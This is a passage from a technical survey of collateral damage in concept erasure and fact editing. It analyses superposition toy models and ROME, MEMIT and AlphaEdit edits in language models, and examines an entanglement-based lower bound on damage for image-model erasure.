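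The second feature's own rarity cancels out of that inequality, which is a problem for a theory about rare features, but it does matter in larger layouts. Elhage and colleagues started with a pentagon of equally important features, each active 5 percent of the time, and made one of them gradually rarer. The other four moved closer to it. When it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best layout switched abruptly to two perpendicular pairs of opposites, which left out the rare feature. In a pentagon, each active feature leaks a little into the two next to it, and the bias has to cut this off. The two perpendicular pairs have no such leak. Once the fifth feature is rare enough, the benefit of storing it no longer outweighs the interference this causes among the other four.

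The toy model supports the first half of the argument, that the rarer a feature is, the more features share its direction. If a feature is rare enough, the network doesn't store it at all, so there is nothing to remove.

### Deleting one corner of a pentagon

In the regular pentagon, where all five directions have length 1, deleting one feature means subtracting the hidden state's component along that feature's direction. Another feature at angle $\theta$ to the deleted one keeps $1 - \cos^2\theta$ of its squared length, and its readout falls by the same proportion. The two neighbours at 72° keep 90 percent, while the two features at 144°, which point nearly the opposite way, keep only 35 percent.

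Besides the loss of length, deleting a feature can make one remaining feature register as another. If the features are numbered 1 to 5 around the pentagon, deleting feature 1 reduces the plane to a line, along which features 2 and 3 point the same way. When only feature 3 is on, output 3 is then 0.35 and output 2 is 0.56, leaving out the bias, so the wrong feature has the stronger reading.

The same sum works for any number of features. If $n$ directions of length 1 spread evenly over $m$ dimensions, meaning that $WW^T = \frac{n}{m}I$, then for any one of them

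$$\sum_{j \neq i}(w_i \cdot w_j)^2 = w_i^T W W^T w_i - 1 = \frac{n}{m} - 1$$

When $n$ features with unit-length directions are spread evenly over $m$ dimensions, each dimension holds a total squared length of $n/m$. Deleting one feature's direction removes that amount, of which 1 comes from the target and $n/m - 1$ from the other features. Shi and colleagues show that no arrangement of unit-length directions has a smaller average overlap than an even one. The total removed is the same for every feature, but how it is divided among the other features can differ a great deal.

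| Layout | Features per dimension | Squared length lost by all other features together | Who loses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair of opposites | 2 | 1 | the partner loses everything |
| Triangle | 1.5 | 0.5 | the two others lose 25% each |
| Pentagon | 2.5 | 1.5 | two lose 10% and two lose 65% |
| Hexagon | 3 | 2 | four lose 25% and the opposite one loses everything |
| 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions | 10 | 9 | about 0.09% each on average |

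The last row is closest in scale to a real layer, although the numbers are only illustrative. The other 9,999 features together lose nine features' worth of squared length, but each loses only about 0.0009 of its own, which corresponds to a typical overlap of 0.03 between two directions.

If superposition were the only cause, removing a feature should therefore do faint damage to thousands of mostly unrelated features. This doesn't look much like the damage in removal experiments. When Gandikota and colleagues erased one object class with ESD-u, accuracy on the other nine fell by 15 points on average. It is hard to explain a drop that large with the calculated loss of 0.09 percent. But ESD-u retrains a large part of the network, whereas the calculation removes a single direction, so much of the damage could come from the method.

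Superposition would most plausibly matter when someone erases many concepts at once, since a single deletion may barely affect other features. In the same layer, deleting 100 independent directions would remove about 9 percent of the squared length of every remaining feature, and deleting 500 would remove about 47 percent. Similarly, closed-form editing worked much better with 100 artists than with 500, though the comparison is loose because the method redirects names instead of deleting directions.

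### Cheap in use, costly in deletion

Interference between rare features does little harm in normal use because they seldom occur together. If two independent features each occur once in a thousand inputs, both occur in about one in a million. When only one occurs, the ReLU usually filters out the interference.

Deleting the target's direction shortens any feature that shares it, every time that feature appears, even when the target is absent. In the pair of opposites, the partner used to fail only when both features were on, but after the deletion it fails whenever it appears. Sharing directions therefore causes little error in normal use but can cause much more when someone edits the network. If the partner is also rare, the average loss barely changes, and a benchmark built from common objects would probably not show the damage.

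Deleting the target makes another feature's readout slightly more accurate when both features are on together. If their directions have overlap $c$, the other feature's readout is $1 + c$ before the deletion and $1 - c^2$ afterwards. With $c = 0.03$, the error falls from 3 percent to 0.09 percent.

### The place of the deletion

All of this damage comes from deleting the feature in the hidden state, where superposition makes features share dimensions. The toy model has one output for each feature, so setting output $i$ to zero changes none of the others. Setting $x_i$ to zero at the input doesn't damage the other outputs either, and it removes the interference that feature $i$ would have caused in them.

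Some real cases resemble the toy model's output. A language model's last layer has one score per token, so blocking a rare token there leaves all other scores unchanged. The model can still generate the same meaning in other words, and traces of the token remain in earlier layers. An image generator has no separate output for a logo, because the same numbers determine both the logo and the laptop lid under it. The nearest equivalents are painting over the logo in the finished picture or changing the prompt, as ProLU does, but neither removes anything from the model.

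The damage also depends on the deletion method. Ordinary projection subtracts the component along the target's direction even when that component is negative and so comes mostly from other features. Subtracting only positive components would avoid the heaviest damage in the pentagon by leaving the two features at 144° untouched, though the two at 72° would still lose 10 percent. This would work less cleanly with several features on at once.

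### Close relatives

The toy model gives little reason to expect damage to closely related features, the kind people notice most, as when removing a horse spoils the donkey. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks on features that always appear together, a crude version of a laptop and its logo. When there were enough dimensions, the network made such features perpendicular. With two sets of ten features and ten hidden dimensions, the features within each set had nearly perpendicular directions, while the two sets overlapped with each other. Deleting a feature in that layout would hardly affect its companions but would damage the unrelated set.

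When a model has too few dimensions for its features, those that occur together lie side by side. Three such pairs in two dimensions formed a hexagon. Projecting out one feature's direction removes 25 percent of its companion's squared length and all of the feature at the opposite corner, which belongs to a different pair. Features that never appear together tend to lie in opposite directions. If a real model represented two laptop makers' logos that way, removing one by plain projection would delete both.

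If two features always occur together and the network has room for only one, it stores their sum, $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$, and discards the difference. No direction then represents the logo alone, so it can't be separated from its companion. In the experiments with three pairs, though, all three pairs merged when the features were on in a quarter to a half of the inputs, and none merged when they were on in less than about 5 percent. Merging would therefore better explain why a common logo that always sits on the same product is hard to remove than why a rare feature is.

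Real models may arrange features less neatly. Shi and colleagues describe later toy models in which a narrow hidden layer or weight decay (a penalty on large weights) makes correlated features cluster together, much as related words do in language models. Deleting one feature in a cluster would damage the others, but this would be because related features have similar directions and would have little to do with crowding. That is the second view, in which an entanglement coefficient measures the overlap between the target and particular concepts.

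### Evidence from language models

The first prediction is that rare, narrow features share units while broad, common ones have their own. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) tested more than 100 features in seven Pythia models, which are open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each feature, they trained a simple classifier that used only a few neurons. In the early layers, the models represented word combinations such as "social security" with small groups of neurons, each of which also responded to many unrelated phrases. In the middle layers, broader properties such as "this text is Python code" seemed to have dedicated neurons.

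This fits the toy model well, but Python code is both broader and more common than "social security", so the comparison can't separate the effect of breadth from that of frequency. A shared neuron also doesn't prove that the features' directions overlap. Shi and colleagues point out that if two perpendicular directions run diagonally to the neurons, every neuron responds to both features, yet deleting one direction still leaves the other intact.

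*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) measured how much token directions overlap in the language models OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia. The last matrix of each model has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and tens of thousands of tokens have to fit into at most a few thousand dimensions. The mean squared overlap between rows was roughly $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of dimensions. For 1,000 dimensions that is 0.001, almost the same as the 0.0009 in the example above, so an even spread is a reasonable first description of how tokens overlap.

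The result is less informative about rare tokens. Randomly chosen directions also have a mean squared overlap of $1/m$, and an average over all pairs doesn't show whether rare tokens overlap more than common ones. In the toy model that Liu and colleagues trained, rarer features had shorter vectors and larger overlaps than frequent ones, whose overlaps were close to the theoretical minimum. But the well-separated group had room for about $m^2/2$ features, which is 500,000 in a model with 1,000 dimensions, several times a typical vocabulary. The tokens of a real language model may never reach the same limit, in which case a rare token could also be well separated. Facts and concepts are far more numerous than tokens, though, and nobody knows how many a model stores.

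### Rare concepts and large dictionaries

Sparse autoencoders also give evidence about frequency. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained three on the middle layer of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million dictionary entries. Rarer concepts needed a larger dictionary to get their own entries. The model could list all the boroughs of London, but the researchers found entries for only about 60 percent of them in the largest dictionary.

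People sometimes take this as evidence that rare concepts are hidden in superposition. It could equally be a limit of the sparse autoencoder, which has a fixed number of entries and whose training favors using them for common concepts. Telling the two explanations apart requires data in which the true directions are known.

Shi and colleagues report such an experiment by Korznikov and coauthors (2026), who mixed 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions and gave the dictionary exactly 3,200 entries. When some features were much more frequent than others, two common types of sparse autoencoder explained 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the directions, almost all of them among the most frequent. The rare directions were known to be in the data, so their absence from the dictionary was a severe failure of recovery. Heavy overlap (32 features per dimension) presumably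 made it worse. Recovery also depended heavily on the type of autoencoder, ranging from 7 to 43 percent across all the types tested.

Larger dictionaries don't settle the matter either, because the extra entries may not correspond to extra features. In another experiment in the survey, the data came from two clusters, but a dictionary with 1,000 entries scored better on the training objective than the best dictionary with two. A rare feature targeted for removal may therefore have no entry to switch off, even when the model represents it well. If it does have one, switching off that entry may still not remove the feature.

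### Measuring superposition, and the gap for image generators

Counting the features in a real network is difficult because nobody has a list of them. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate the number from a sparse autoencoder. They compute each entry's share $p_i$ of the total activation and turn the shares into an effective number of features:

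$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives the degree of superposition. In toy models, where the true value is known, the estimate correlated with it at 0.94. In the smallest Pythia model, superposition peaked in an early layer, in line with what Gurnee and colleagues found. The paper gives two figures for that layer, 5,600 effective features in the text and 10,000 in a caption, which would be roughly 11 or 20 per neuron. But the formula gives rare features very little weight, so it can't show how superposition affects them.

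In the same study, Bereska and colleagues found almost no superposition in small transformers that reverse or sort a sequence. As the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, the networks never represented more effective features than they had dimensions, and their performance collapsed when they had too few dimensions. This is probably because these tasks use most of their features on every input, and sharing directions helps only when features are usually off.

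The image networks in this research are classifiers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) compared ordinary versions of the image classifier ResNet18 with versions trained to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes designed to fool a network. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the resistant versions better. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, but note that it is a proxy because superposition can't be measured directly in real models. Bereska and colleagues got a more mixed result with their own estimate. The same kind of training roughly doubled the number of effective features in some easy two-class tasks and cut it by up to 60 percent in ten-class ones.

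If adversarial training reduces superposition, it may do so by discarding small features. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, trained toy models on 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, whose values were 30 times smaller. Adversarial training made the models drop exactly the 70 weak features at every sparsity tested. These features accounted for a small share of the loss but were no rarer than the others. Elimadi also reports that the dropped features had more harmful overlaps, but this is weak evidence because it relies on the directions of near-zero vectors.

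The toy model, the neuron study, the token overlaps and the link between frequency and dictionary size all concern artificial data or language models, not image generators. The closest result for image generators is from *SAeUron*, where even randomly chosen dictionary entries carried information about an object. Overlapping directions would explain this, but so would the model keeping information about the object in many places. The objects were also common rather than rare. A direct test would be to take logos of the same size that differ in how often they appear in the training data, delete each one's direction in the same layer, and measure the effects on the product and on a large set of unrelated features.

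## The same view applied to single facts in language models

Single facts in a language model are a more direct test of superposition than logos or object classes, because researchers can change one fact with a short equation and calculate the effect on every other fact. A fact such as "the Space Needle is in Seattle" is small because it takes only a few words and has a narrow meaning. It can be common or rare in the training data, and the equation gives very different results for common and rare facts.

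### Rewriting a fact with a rank-one edit

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first looked for where a model recalls a fact. They added noise to the subject of a prompt, which made GPT-2 XL less likely to give the right answer, and then restored the original activations one position and layer at a time. As expected, restoring the last layers just before the answer helped. Restoring the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name also helped, mostly through the feed-forward layers. Their editing method, ROME, therefore changes a single feed-forward layer in the middle of the network.

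ROME treats the layer's output matrix $W$ as a store of key-value pairs. The key $k$ is the input to $W$ at the last token of the subject's name, and the value is the output $Wk$. To change the model's location for the Space Needle to Paris, ROME averages the key over 50 short random texts placed before the name. It then uses gradient descent to find a value $v$ that makes the model answer "Paris".

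The new pair should disturb the old ones as little as possible. Let the columns of $K$ be the old keys and the columns of $V$ their values. The matrix $C = KK^T$, the covariance of the keys, records how heavily they use each direction. If training has made $W$ the best least-squares fit to the old pairs, then $WC = VK^T$. ROME looks for the matrix $\hat W$ that fits the old pairs as well as possible while giving exactly $\hat W k_i = v_i$ for the edited fact $i$. With a Lagrange multiplier $\Lambda$ for that condition, the solution satisfies $\hat W C = VK^T + \Lambda k_i^T$. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives

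$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_i)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_i - Wk_i}{k_i^T C^{-1} k_i}$$

The change is a rank-one edit, meaning one column times one row. The keys from training are not available, so ROME estimates $C$ from a sample of Wikipedia text.

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, worked out what this does to any other fact $j$. Multiplying the change by $k_j$ gives

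$$\hat W k_j - W k_j = p(i,j)\,(v_i - Wk_i), \qquad p(i,j) = \frac{u_i \cdot k_j}{u_i \cdot k_i}, \qquad u_i = C^{-1}k_i$$

When an edit changes the layer's output for fact $i$, the output for fact $j$ changes by $p(i,j)$ times that change. Whitening multiplies every key by $C^{-1/2}$, which rescales the space so that the keys are spread equally in all directions. The numerator of $p(i,j)$ is the dot product of the two whitened keys, so the edit leaves the output for fact $j$ unchanged only if those keys are perpendicular.

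When there are more keys than dimensions, they can't all be perpendicular. Summed over all stored keys, including $i$ itself, the squared coefficients come to

$$\sum_j p(i,j)^2 = \frac{1}{k_i^T C^{-1} k_i}$$

With $n$ keys in $d$ dimensions, $k_i^T C^{-1} k_i$ averages $d/n$. For a fact at that average, the squared side effects on all other facts add up to $n/d - 1$, the same total as when deleting one of many evenly spread directions in the toy model. With 10,000 facts in 1,000 dimensions, a typical $p$ would therefore again be about 0.03.

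### A common fact and two rare ones

An average hides how unevenly the formula distributes the damage. Suppose a layer has two dimensions and three keys: $(1, 0)$, which occurs 100 times, and $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, which occur once each. Then

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 100.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 1.64 \end{pmatrix}$$

For an edit to the third fact, $C^{-1}k_3$ is proportional to $(0.6, 80)$. The common fact moves by $0.6/64.36$, or 0.9 percent of the edit, while the other rare fact moves by $80/64.36$, or 124 percent, which is more than the edited fact itself moves. If the formula ignored frequency and used the identity matrix for $C$, the two figures would be 60 and 80 percent.

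The formula minimises the total squared error over all occurrences. The common key counts 100 times, so the formula keeps the error on it small and shifts error to a rare fact, which adds little to the total. In units of the squared edit size, the total error on the other two facts is 1.6, compared with 36.6 when the formula ignores frequency. Editing the common fact instead would also damage the rare facts, moving the third by 37 percent and the second by 29 percent in the opposite direction.

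These numbers come from the formula, not an experiment, and three keys in two dimensions are far more crowded than usual. But they do show why tests could miss this damage. A benchmark that samples facts in proportion to how often they occur will consist mostly of the facts that the formula protects.

### How much the keys of real facts overlap

Hu and colleagues took 128 subjects from CounterFact, a collection of factual statements for testing edits, and calculated $p$ for every pair in every layer of 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 2, GPT-J, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 families. They found overlap in every layer. Most coefficients were close to zero, but the distribution had heavy tails, meaning a few pairs overlapped strongly. In larger models, the coefficients were more concentrated around zero.

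This fits the superposition account, since features have to share dimensions less when a model has more of them. But the evidence on model size is weaker than it looks, because Hu and colleagues measured the trend with kurtosis, a statistic that describes the shape of a distribution. They took higher kurtosis to mean less superposition, but kurtosis would stay the same if every overlap became ten times larger. Their plots of the coefficients are better evidence that overlaps are smaller in larger models. They also concluded from kurtosis that superposition increases in later layers, whereas Gurnee's and Bereska's teams used other measures and found the most superposition in early layers.

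Some of the strongest overlaps have a simpler explanation than the close relation in meaning that Hu and colleagues suggest. In the first layer of GPT-J, the coefficient was 1.00 for the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky, and for "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1". GPT-J runs attention and the feed-forward layer in parallel, so the first feed-forward layer receives only the last token of a name. If two names end in the same token, as these pairs probably do, their keys must be identical regardless of what facts the model stores about them. An edit in that layer that made French Mayakovsky's native language would do the same for Bukovsky, but ROME edits a middle layer, where the keys also reflect the rest of the name.

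The study doesn't compare rare subjects with common ones, so it can't confirm the pattern in the three-key example.

### What a single edit does to neighbouring facts

CounterFact contains 21,919 statements, each with a false answer to write into the model. To measure damage to other facts, it includes questions about other subjects that share the original true answer, such as other landmarks in Seattle. The neighbourhood score is the share of these questions for which the model still gives the true answer a higher probability than the false one.

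After single edits with ROME, the neighbourhood score fell from 78.1 to 75.4 percent on GPT-2 XL and from 83.0 to 78.9 percent on GPT-J. The edits succeeded almost every time. Fine-tuning one layer on the new fact, without limiting how far the weights could move, succeeded every time, but it reduced the score to 40.4 percent on GPT-2 XL and 10.3 percent on GPT-J. The facts were equally small in both cases, so most of the damage from fine-tuning came from the method.

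A second benchmark, zsRE, checks randomly chosen facts, and accuracy on these was 24.2 percent both before and after editing with ROME. Meng and colleagues warn that this test is insensitive because editing is most likely to damage facts about related subjects. Superposition alone would spread the damage thinly over mostly unrelated facts. The larger loss on neighbours therefore suggests that related subjects have similar keys, which is closer to the entanglement explanation.

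The neighbourhood score also doesn't measure damage to other facts about the edited subject, because its questions are always about other subjects. ROME computes the key from the subject alone, so all facts about the Space Needle share one key and have $p = 1$. An edit that moves the tower to Paris therefore makes its full change to the layer's output whenever the model recalls the tower's height or architect. To protect those facts, ROME tries to choose a new value that leaves the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a" unchanged.

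### Thousands of edits

Each further edit adds side effects. If the changes point in random directions, the disturbance to an unedited fact grows with the square root of the number of edits. With a typical $p$ of 0.03, the disturbance after 1,000 edits would be about 0.95 times the size of one edit, so the model's output for an untouched fact would have shifted nearly as far as if someone had rewritten it. Hu and colleagues describe the growth as linear, which is the case if the changes all point the same way.

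In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) made up to 1,000 ROME edits in a row to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. At first, nearly every new edit succeeded, but the models gradually lost earlier edits, and their neighbourhood scores and performance on ordinary language tasks slowly declined. Then, somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits, a single edit ruined the model. Such "disabling edits" changed the layer about 400 times as much as normal ones.

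The abrupt collapse was largely a programming problem. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) traced it to the original code and made 5,000 consecutive edits to GPT-J with a corrected version, without a collapse. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) attributes the collapse to a mismatch between keys that ROME computed with text before the subject and keys it computed without that text. When the researchers used the keys with preceding text for both editing and testing, the edits that had previously ruined a model left 89 to 100 percent of unrelated test facts intact. Interference is therefore a plausible cause of the slow decline but not of the abrupt collapse, and Hu and colleagues go too far in calling superposition the fundamental reason repeated editing fails.

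Writing many facts together also helps. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT, which solves for a whole batch of facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. Its update for one layer is

$$\Delta = R K_1^T\,(C_0 + K_1 K_1^T)^{-1}$$

where $K_1$ holds the keys of the new facts, $R$ the changes still needed in their values, and $C_0$ the covariance of the old keys, with a weight that sets how strongly to protect them. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, the neighbourhood score was still 73.7 percent, compared with 83.5 before editing.

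### Keeping edits out of occupied directions

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to remove the interference altogether. They collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix $K_0$ and build a projection $P$ onto its null space, the directions that none of those keys use. Every change to the weights then has the form $\Delta P$. Since $PK_0 = 0$,

$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

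and the output for every fact in the sample stays exactly the same. In practice, 100,000 keys leave no direction completely unused. AlphaEdit therefore treats a direction as free if the corresponding eigenvalue of $K_0K_0^T$ is below 0.01.

The three-key example shows how this approximation can damage a rare fact. If the method is to protect the common fact and the first rare one while editing the third, $K_0K_0^T$ has eigenvalues 100 and 1. With a cutoff below 1, the method finds no free direction and cannot make the edit. With a cutoff between 1 and 100, it treats the direction $(0, 1)$ as free, even though the first rare fact lies exactly along it. The edit then leaves the common fact unchanged and moves the rare one by 125 percent. This is again only a calculation, but it suggests that the directions treated as free are often those that rare facts use.

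The table shows results on CounterFact from the tests of MEMIT and AlphaEdit, and from a later replication. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) reran AlphaEdit with its published code and extended it to 10,000 edits. Both score columns compare the probabilities of two answers, so a model with no knowledge left would score about 50 percent in each.

| Model | Method | Edits | New answer preferred | Neighbourhood score |
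|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | None | 0 | 15.2% | 83.5% |
| GPT-J | ROME, one at a time | 10,000 | 50.2% | 50.2% |
| GPT-J | MEMIT, all at once | 10,000 | 98.9% | 73.7% |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit, batches of 100 | 2,000 | 99.8% | 75.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 0 | 7.9% | 89.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | MEMIT, batches of 100 | 2,000 | 65.7% | 51.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | AlphaEdit, batches of 100 | 2,000 | 98.9% | 67.9% |
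| Llama 3 8B | AlphaEdit, batches of 100 | 5,000 | 49.0% | 49.5% |

AlphaEdit is clearly better than MEMIT at 2,000 edits, but Llama 3's accuracy on neighbouring facts still falls by more than 20 points. Accuracy on the random facts of zsRE doesn't fall at all, so here too the damage is mainly to related facts. By 5,000 edits, Llama 3 is at chance level on both scores. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also falls from about 0.6 to 0.1 by 10,000 edits, and it becomes worse at telling which requests to refuse.

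Suresh and Hariharan found that AlphaEdit worked on Qwen2.5 and small Llama 3.2 models but failed on Phi-3 and Gemma 2. Gemma 2 rescales the output of its feed-forward layers, so a change in the weights doesn't affect the result as simply as the equation assumes. The Phi-3 failure is harder to interpret because the model scored near chance before any edits. GPT-J fell to chance at 5,000 edits but was back at 98 percent success at 10,000, a recovery that accumulating damage can't easily explain.

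Liu, Liu and Li (2026) got a different result for GPT-J in *BetaEdit*. In their tests, AlphaEdit's success rate was still 96 percent after 5,000 edits, so the drop in the reproduction looks like an evaluation error. On Llama 3, they also saw a complete collapse. They directly measured how much the outputs for $K_0$ changed, which should be zero. The change grew steadily with the number of edits and was often larger for AlphaEdit than for MEMIT.

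Their own method, BetaEdit, adds a penalty for this leakage and regularly updates the projection to protect earlier edits as well. After 10,000 edits to Llama 3, made one at a time, 73 percent held and general knowledge was nearly intact. But accuracy on neighbouring facts fell from 21.8 to 10.2 percent on a stricter measure that requires the true answer to come first. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) lists two further repairs, EvoEdit and LOKI, and points out that any projection based on a finite sample of keys is approximate.

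One of Liu and colleagues' experiments comes close to testing interference directly. They moved the edit from the last token of the subject to the last token of the prompt, which is often a word like "is" and therefore gives many facts nearly the same key. On Llama 3, the move lowered success from 97 to 55 percent after 300 edits, and from 96 percent to zero after 2,000. The formula predicts this for large overlaps, although the end of the prompt may simply be a worse place to store facts.

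### Whether a fact is small when others depend on it

If a language model is edited to say that the Space Needle is in Paris, it should also say that the Space Needle is in France and that a visitor from Seattle needs a passport to see it. The RippleEdits benchmark tests about 5,000 edits for consequences like these. Its six kinds of question include ones about what the new fact logically implies and, as *PropMEND* (2025) explains, ones that combine the new fact with something else the model knows about the new answer. According to *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, methods that change the weights scored below 50 percent. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked better, and edits about obscure subjects did better than edits about famous ones.

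*SUIT* (2025), which presents another editing method, reports results for 100 single edits about popular subjects. After the edits, the model got 21 percent of the logical consequences right with AlphaEdit and 26 percent with SUIT. On other facts about the same subjects, which should not have changed, it scored 60 percent with AlphaEdit and 50 percent with SUIT. Some of the errors may involve facts the model didn't know before the edit, but a large loss would be unsurprising when all facts about a subject share a key.

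These percentages are rough. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that the benchmark scores only edits that pass an initial check. In its tests, between 18 and 99 of the 100 edits passed, depending on the model and method, so the averages cover different sets of facts.

Many other facts can therefore depend on a fact that is only a few words long. As with the BMW and its badge, this makes the target ambiguous. If someone wants a model to forget who a person's brother is, the model may still be able to infer the answer from the names of the brother's parents. Removing those names as well makes the erasure more complete, but it is collateral damage if the target is defined more narrowly. Famous subjects probably have more such dependent facts, which would explain why edits about them do worse.

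### Overwriting a fact and removing it

Nearly all of this evidence comes from replacing facts rather than removing them. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) notes that the answer ROME writes in CounterFact tests is always false. For collateral damage, replacement is a reasonable stand-in for removal, because $p(i,j)$ doesn't depend on the new value. Replacing "Seattle" with "Paris" or with "I don't know" disturbs the same facts in the same proportions, though the absolute size of the damage can differ because it also depends on how far the new value is from the old one.

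The neighbourhood score is less suited to removal because it can miss large drops in the probability of a neighbour's true answer. It compares that probability only with the probability of the newly written answer. If an edit reduced the true answer from 60 to 5 percent, the neighbour would still pass as long as the new answer stayed below 5 percent.

Successfully replacing a fact is weak evidence that the old one is gone. An edit counts as successful when the new answer is more probable than the old one, even if the old one would still appear in a good share of sampled answers. ROME's edits also work in only one direction. Changing the location of the Space Needle leaves "the iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" in place, and Meng and colleagues note that altering both takes two edits. Such remnants may be acceptable when the goal is to replace a fact, but they mean that the old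 fact has not been fully removed.

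## Second view: damage follows overlap with related concepts and contexts

Editing one fact in a language model harmed facts about related subjects more than it harmed randomly chosen facts. The second view generalizes from this finding and holds that damage depends on how much the target overlaps with other concepts, and very little on its size. On this view, a horse is hard to remove from an image model because ponies and donkeys are so similar to it. A castle can take up just as much of the picture but should be easier to remove, because it overlaps less with related concepts.

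Wang and colleagues make the most detailed case for this view, with a theorem and a test of 13 removal methods. Their targets are all common objects, such as horses and cars, that usually fill much of the picture. The experiments vary overlap but not size, so nobody yet knows whether size matters when overlap stays the same.

### Measuring overlap

Wang and colleagues pick one cross-attention layer and one sampling step. For a prompt $p$ and a model with weights $\theta$, the activation $\Phi_\theta(p)$ is that layer's output averaged over all positions in the image grid. The activation region $R_c$ of a concept $c$ contains the activations of all prompts whose pictures show $c$. The thickened region $R_c^{(\rho)}$ adds every point within a distance $\rho$ of it. The entanglement coefficient of a target $u$ is the share of its thickened region that other concepts also occupy:

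$$\kappa = \frac{\text{vol}\left(R_u^{(\rho)} \cap \bigcup_{c \neq u} R_c^{(\rho)}\right)}{\text{vol}\left(R_u^{(\rho)}\right)}$$

Volumes in a high-dimensional space are impractical to compute, so the researchers estimate $\kappa$ from samples. They ran 50 prompts per concept through Stable Diffusion 1.4 and recorded the activations in the middle of the U-Net at step 25 of 50. For each target, they took ten candidate concepts and kept as neighbours those whose average activation was close to the target's. They counted a target sample as overlapping if it was at least as close to some neighbour's sample as two typical target samples are to each other. The estimate of $\kappa$ is the fraction of target samples that overlap.

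The result was 0.89 for dog, 0.82 for bear, 0.81 for horse, 0.77 for cat and 0.27 for castle. The number of neighbours hardly matters. Horse has seven, but mare alone covers 78 percent of horse samples. Pony raises this to 81 percent, and the other five add nothing. Castle has six neighbours, including palace and fortress, and each covers only 5 to 12 percent of castle samples.

The ranking of the targets varies less than their coefficients. Castle's coefficient ranged from 0.00 to 0.39 across six layers and was slightly higher than cat's at one of them. At sampling step 10, castle's coefficient was 0.77.

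### A lower bound on damage

The theorem relates two quantities, $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$. A model achieves $\varepsilon$-robust erasure if no prompt produces the target with probability above $\varepsilon$. The preservation error $\gamma$ is an upper bound on the average distance the edit moves activations for prompts about other concepts. This average is $\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\Phi_{\hat\theta}(p) - \Phi_\theta(p)\rVert$, where $\hat\theta$ denotes the edited weights.

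The first assumption is that generation is smooth: if an activation moves by some distance, the probability that the picture shows the target changes by at most $L$ times that distance. The second is that erasure moves every activation in the target's region by at least some minimum $\Delta$. The theorem then states that

$$\gamma \geq \kappa\,\frac{1-\varepsilon}{L}$$

The proof has three steps:

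1. A prompt in the target's region produces the target with probability 1 before the edit and at most $\varepsilon$ afterwards. Because generation is smooth, its activation must have moved by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$.
2. Other concepts occupy a share $\kappa$ of that region. Prompts about them that land there must move by the same amount.
3. If at least a share $\kappa$ of all prompts about other concepts lands there, the average movement is at least $\kappa(1-\varepsilon)/L$.

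Perfect erasure therefore always causes some movement elsewhere when $\kappa$ is above zero. To estimate $L$, Wang and colleagues compared hundreds of pairs of prompts, such as "horse" and "stallion", and found that the probabilities differed by at most 0.174 per unit of distance. This gives a minimum average movement of 4.4 units for "horse" when $\varepsilon = 0.05$. The second assumption adds little, because step 1 derives a minimum movement from smoothness alone.

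### From the target's region to other concepts' prompts

The third step is the weak one because it needs an extra assumption. $\kappa$ is a fraction of the target's region, while $\gamma$ is an average over prompts about everything else. To connect them, the proof assumes that the share of other concepts' prompts that land in the overlap is at least $\kappa$, which Wang and colleagues call mass–volume regularity. They argue that this holds if activations spread roughly evenly over each concept's region.

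If the other prompts are spread evenly, the share that lands in the overlap is $\kappa V_u / V_o$ rather than $\kappa$, where $V_u$ is the volume of the target's region and $V_o$ is the combined volume of the other regions. This share reaches $\kappa$ only if the target's region is at least as large as all the others combined. Suppose a target lies entirely inside other concepts' regions, so that $\kappa = 1$, but has a hundredth of their volume. The assumption places all the other prompts in the overlap, whereas an even spread places 1 percent there, which makes the lower bound 100 times smaller.

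This matters most for features with a narrow meaning, because their regions are presumably small. Every picture of an Apple laptop is also a picture of a laptop, so $\kappa$ would be close to 1, but only some laptop prompts produce an Apple. The damage to laptops would depend on the share of laptop prompts that fall in the target's region, which is the reverse of $\kappa$. If the formula were corrected to use this share, the minimum damage would be lower for a narrow target than for a broad one.

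Judging by the researchers' own figures, the assumption seems to fail for large objects too. They classify pictures using 65 concepts, five of which are neighbours of dog, and report negligible overlap with the rest. Even if every prompt for a neighbour landed in dog's region, that would be 5 of the 64 other concepts, or 8 percent, not 89 percent.

The measured movements support the same conclusion. When the fine-tuning method STEREO erased horse, activations moved by about 9.0 units for neighbours and 2.1 for unrelated concepts. If the 57 concepts that aren't neighbours all behave like the unrelated ones, the average movement is 2.9 units, below the theorem's minimum of 4.3 for $L = 0.174$. A larger true $L$ would remove the contradiction but also weaken the bound.

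### Thirteen methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4

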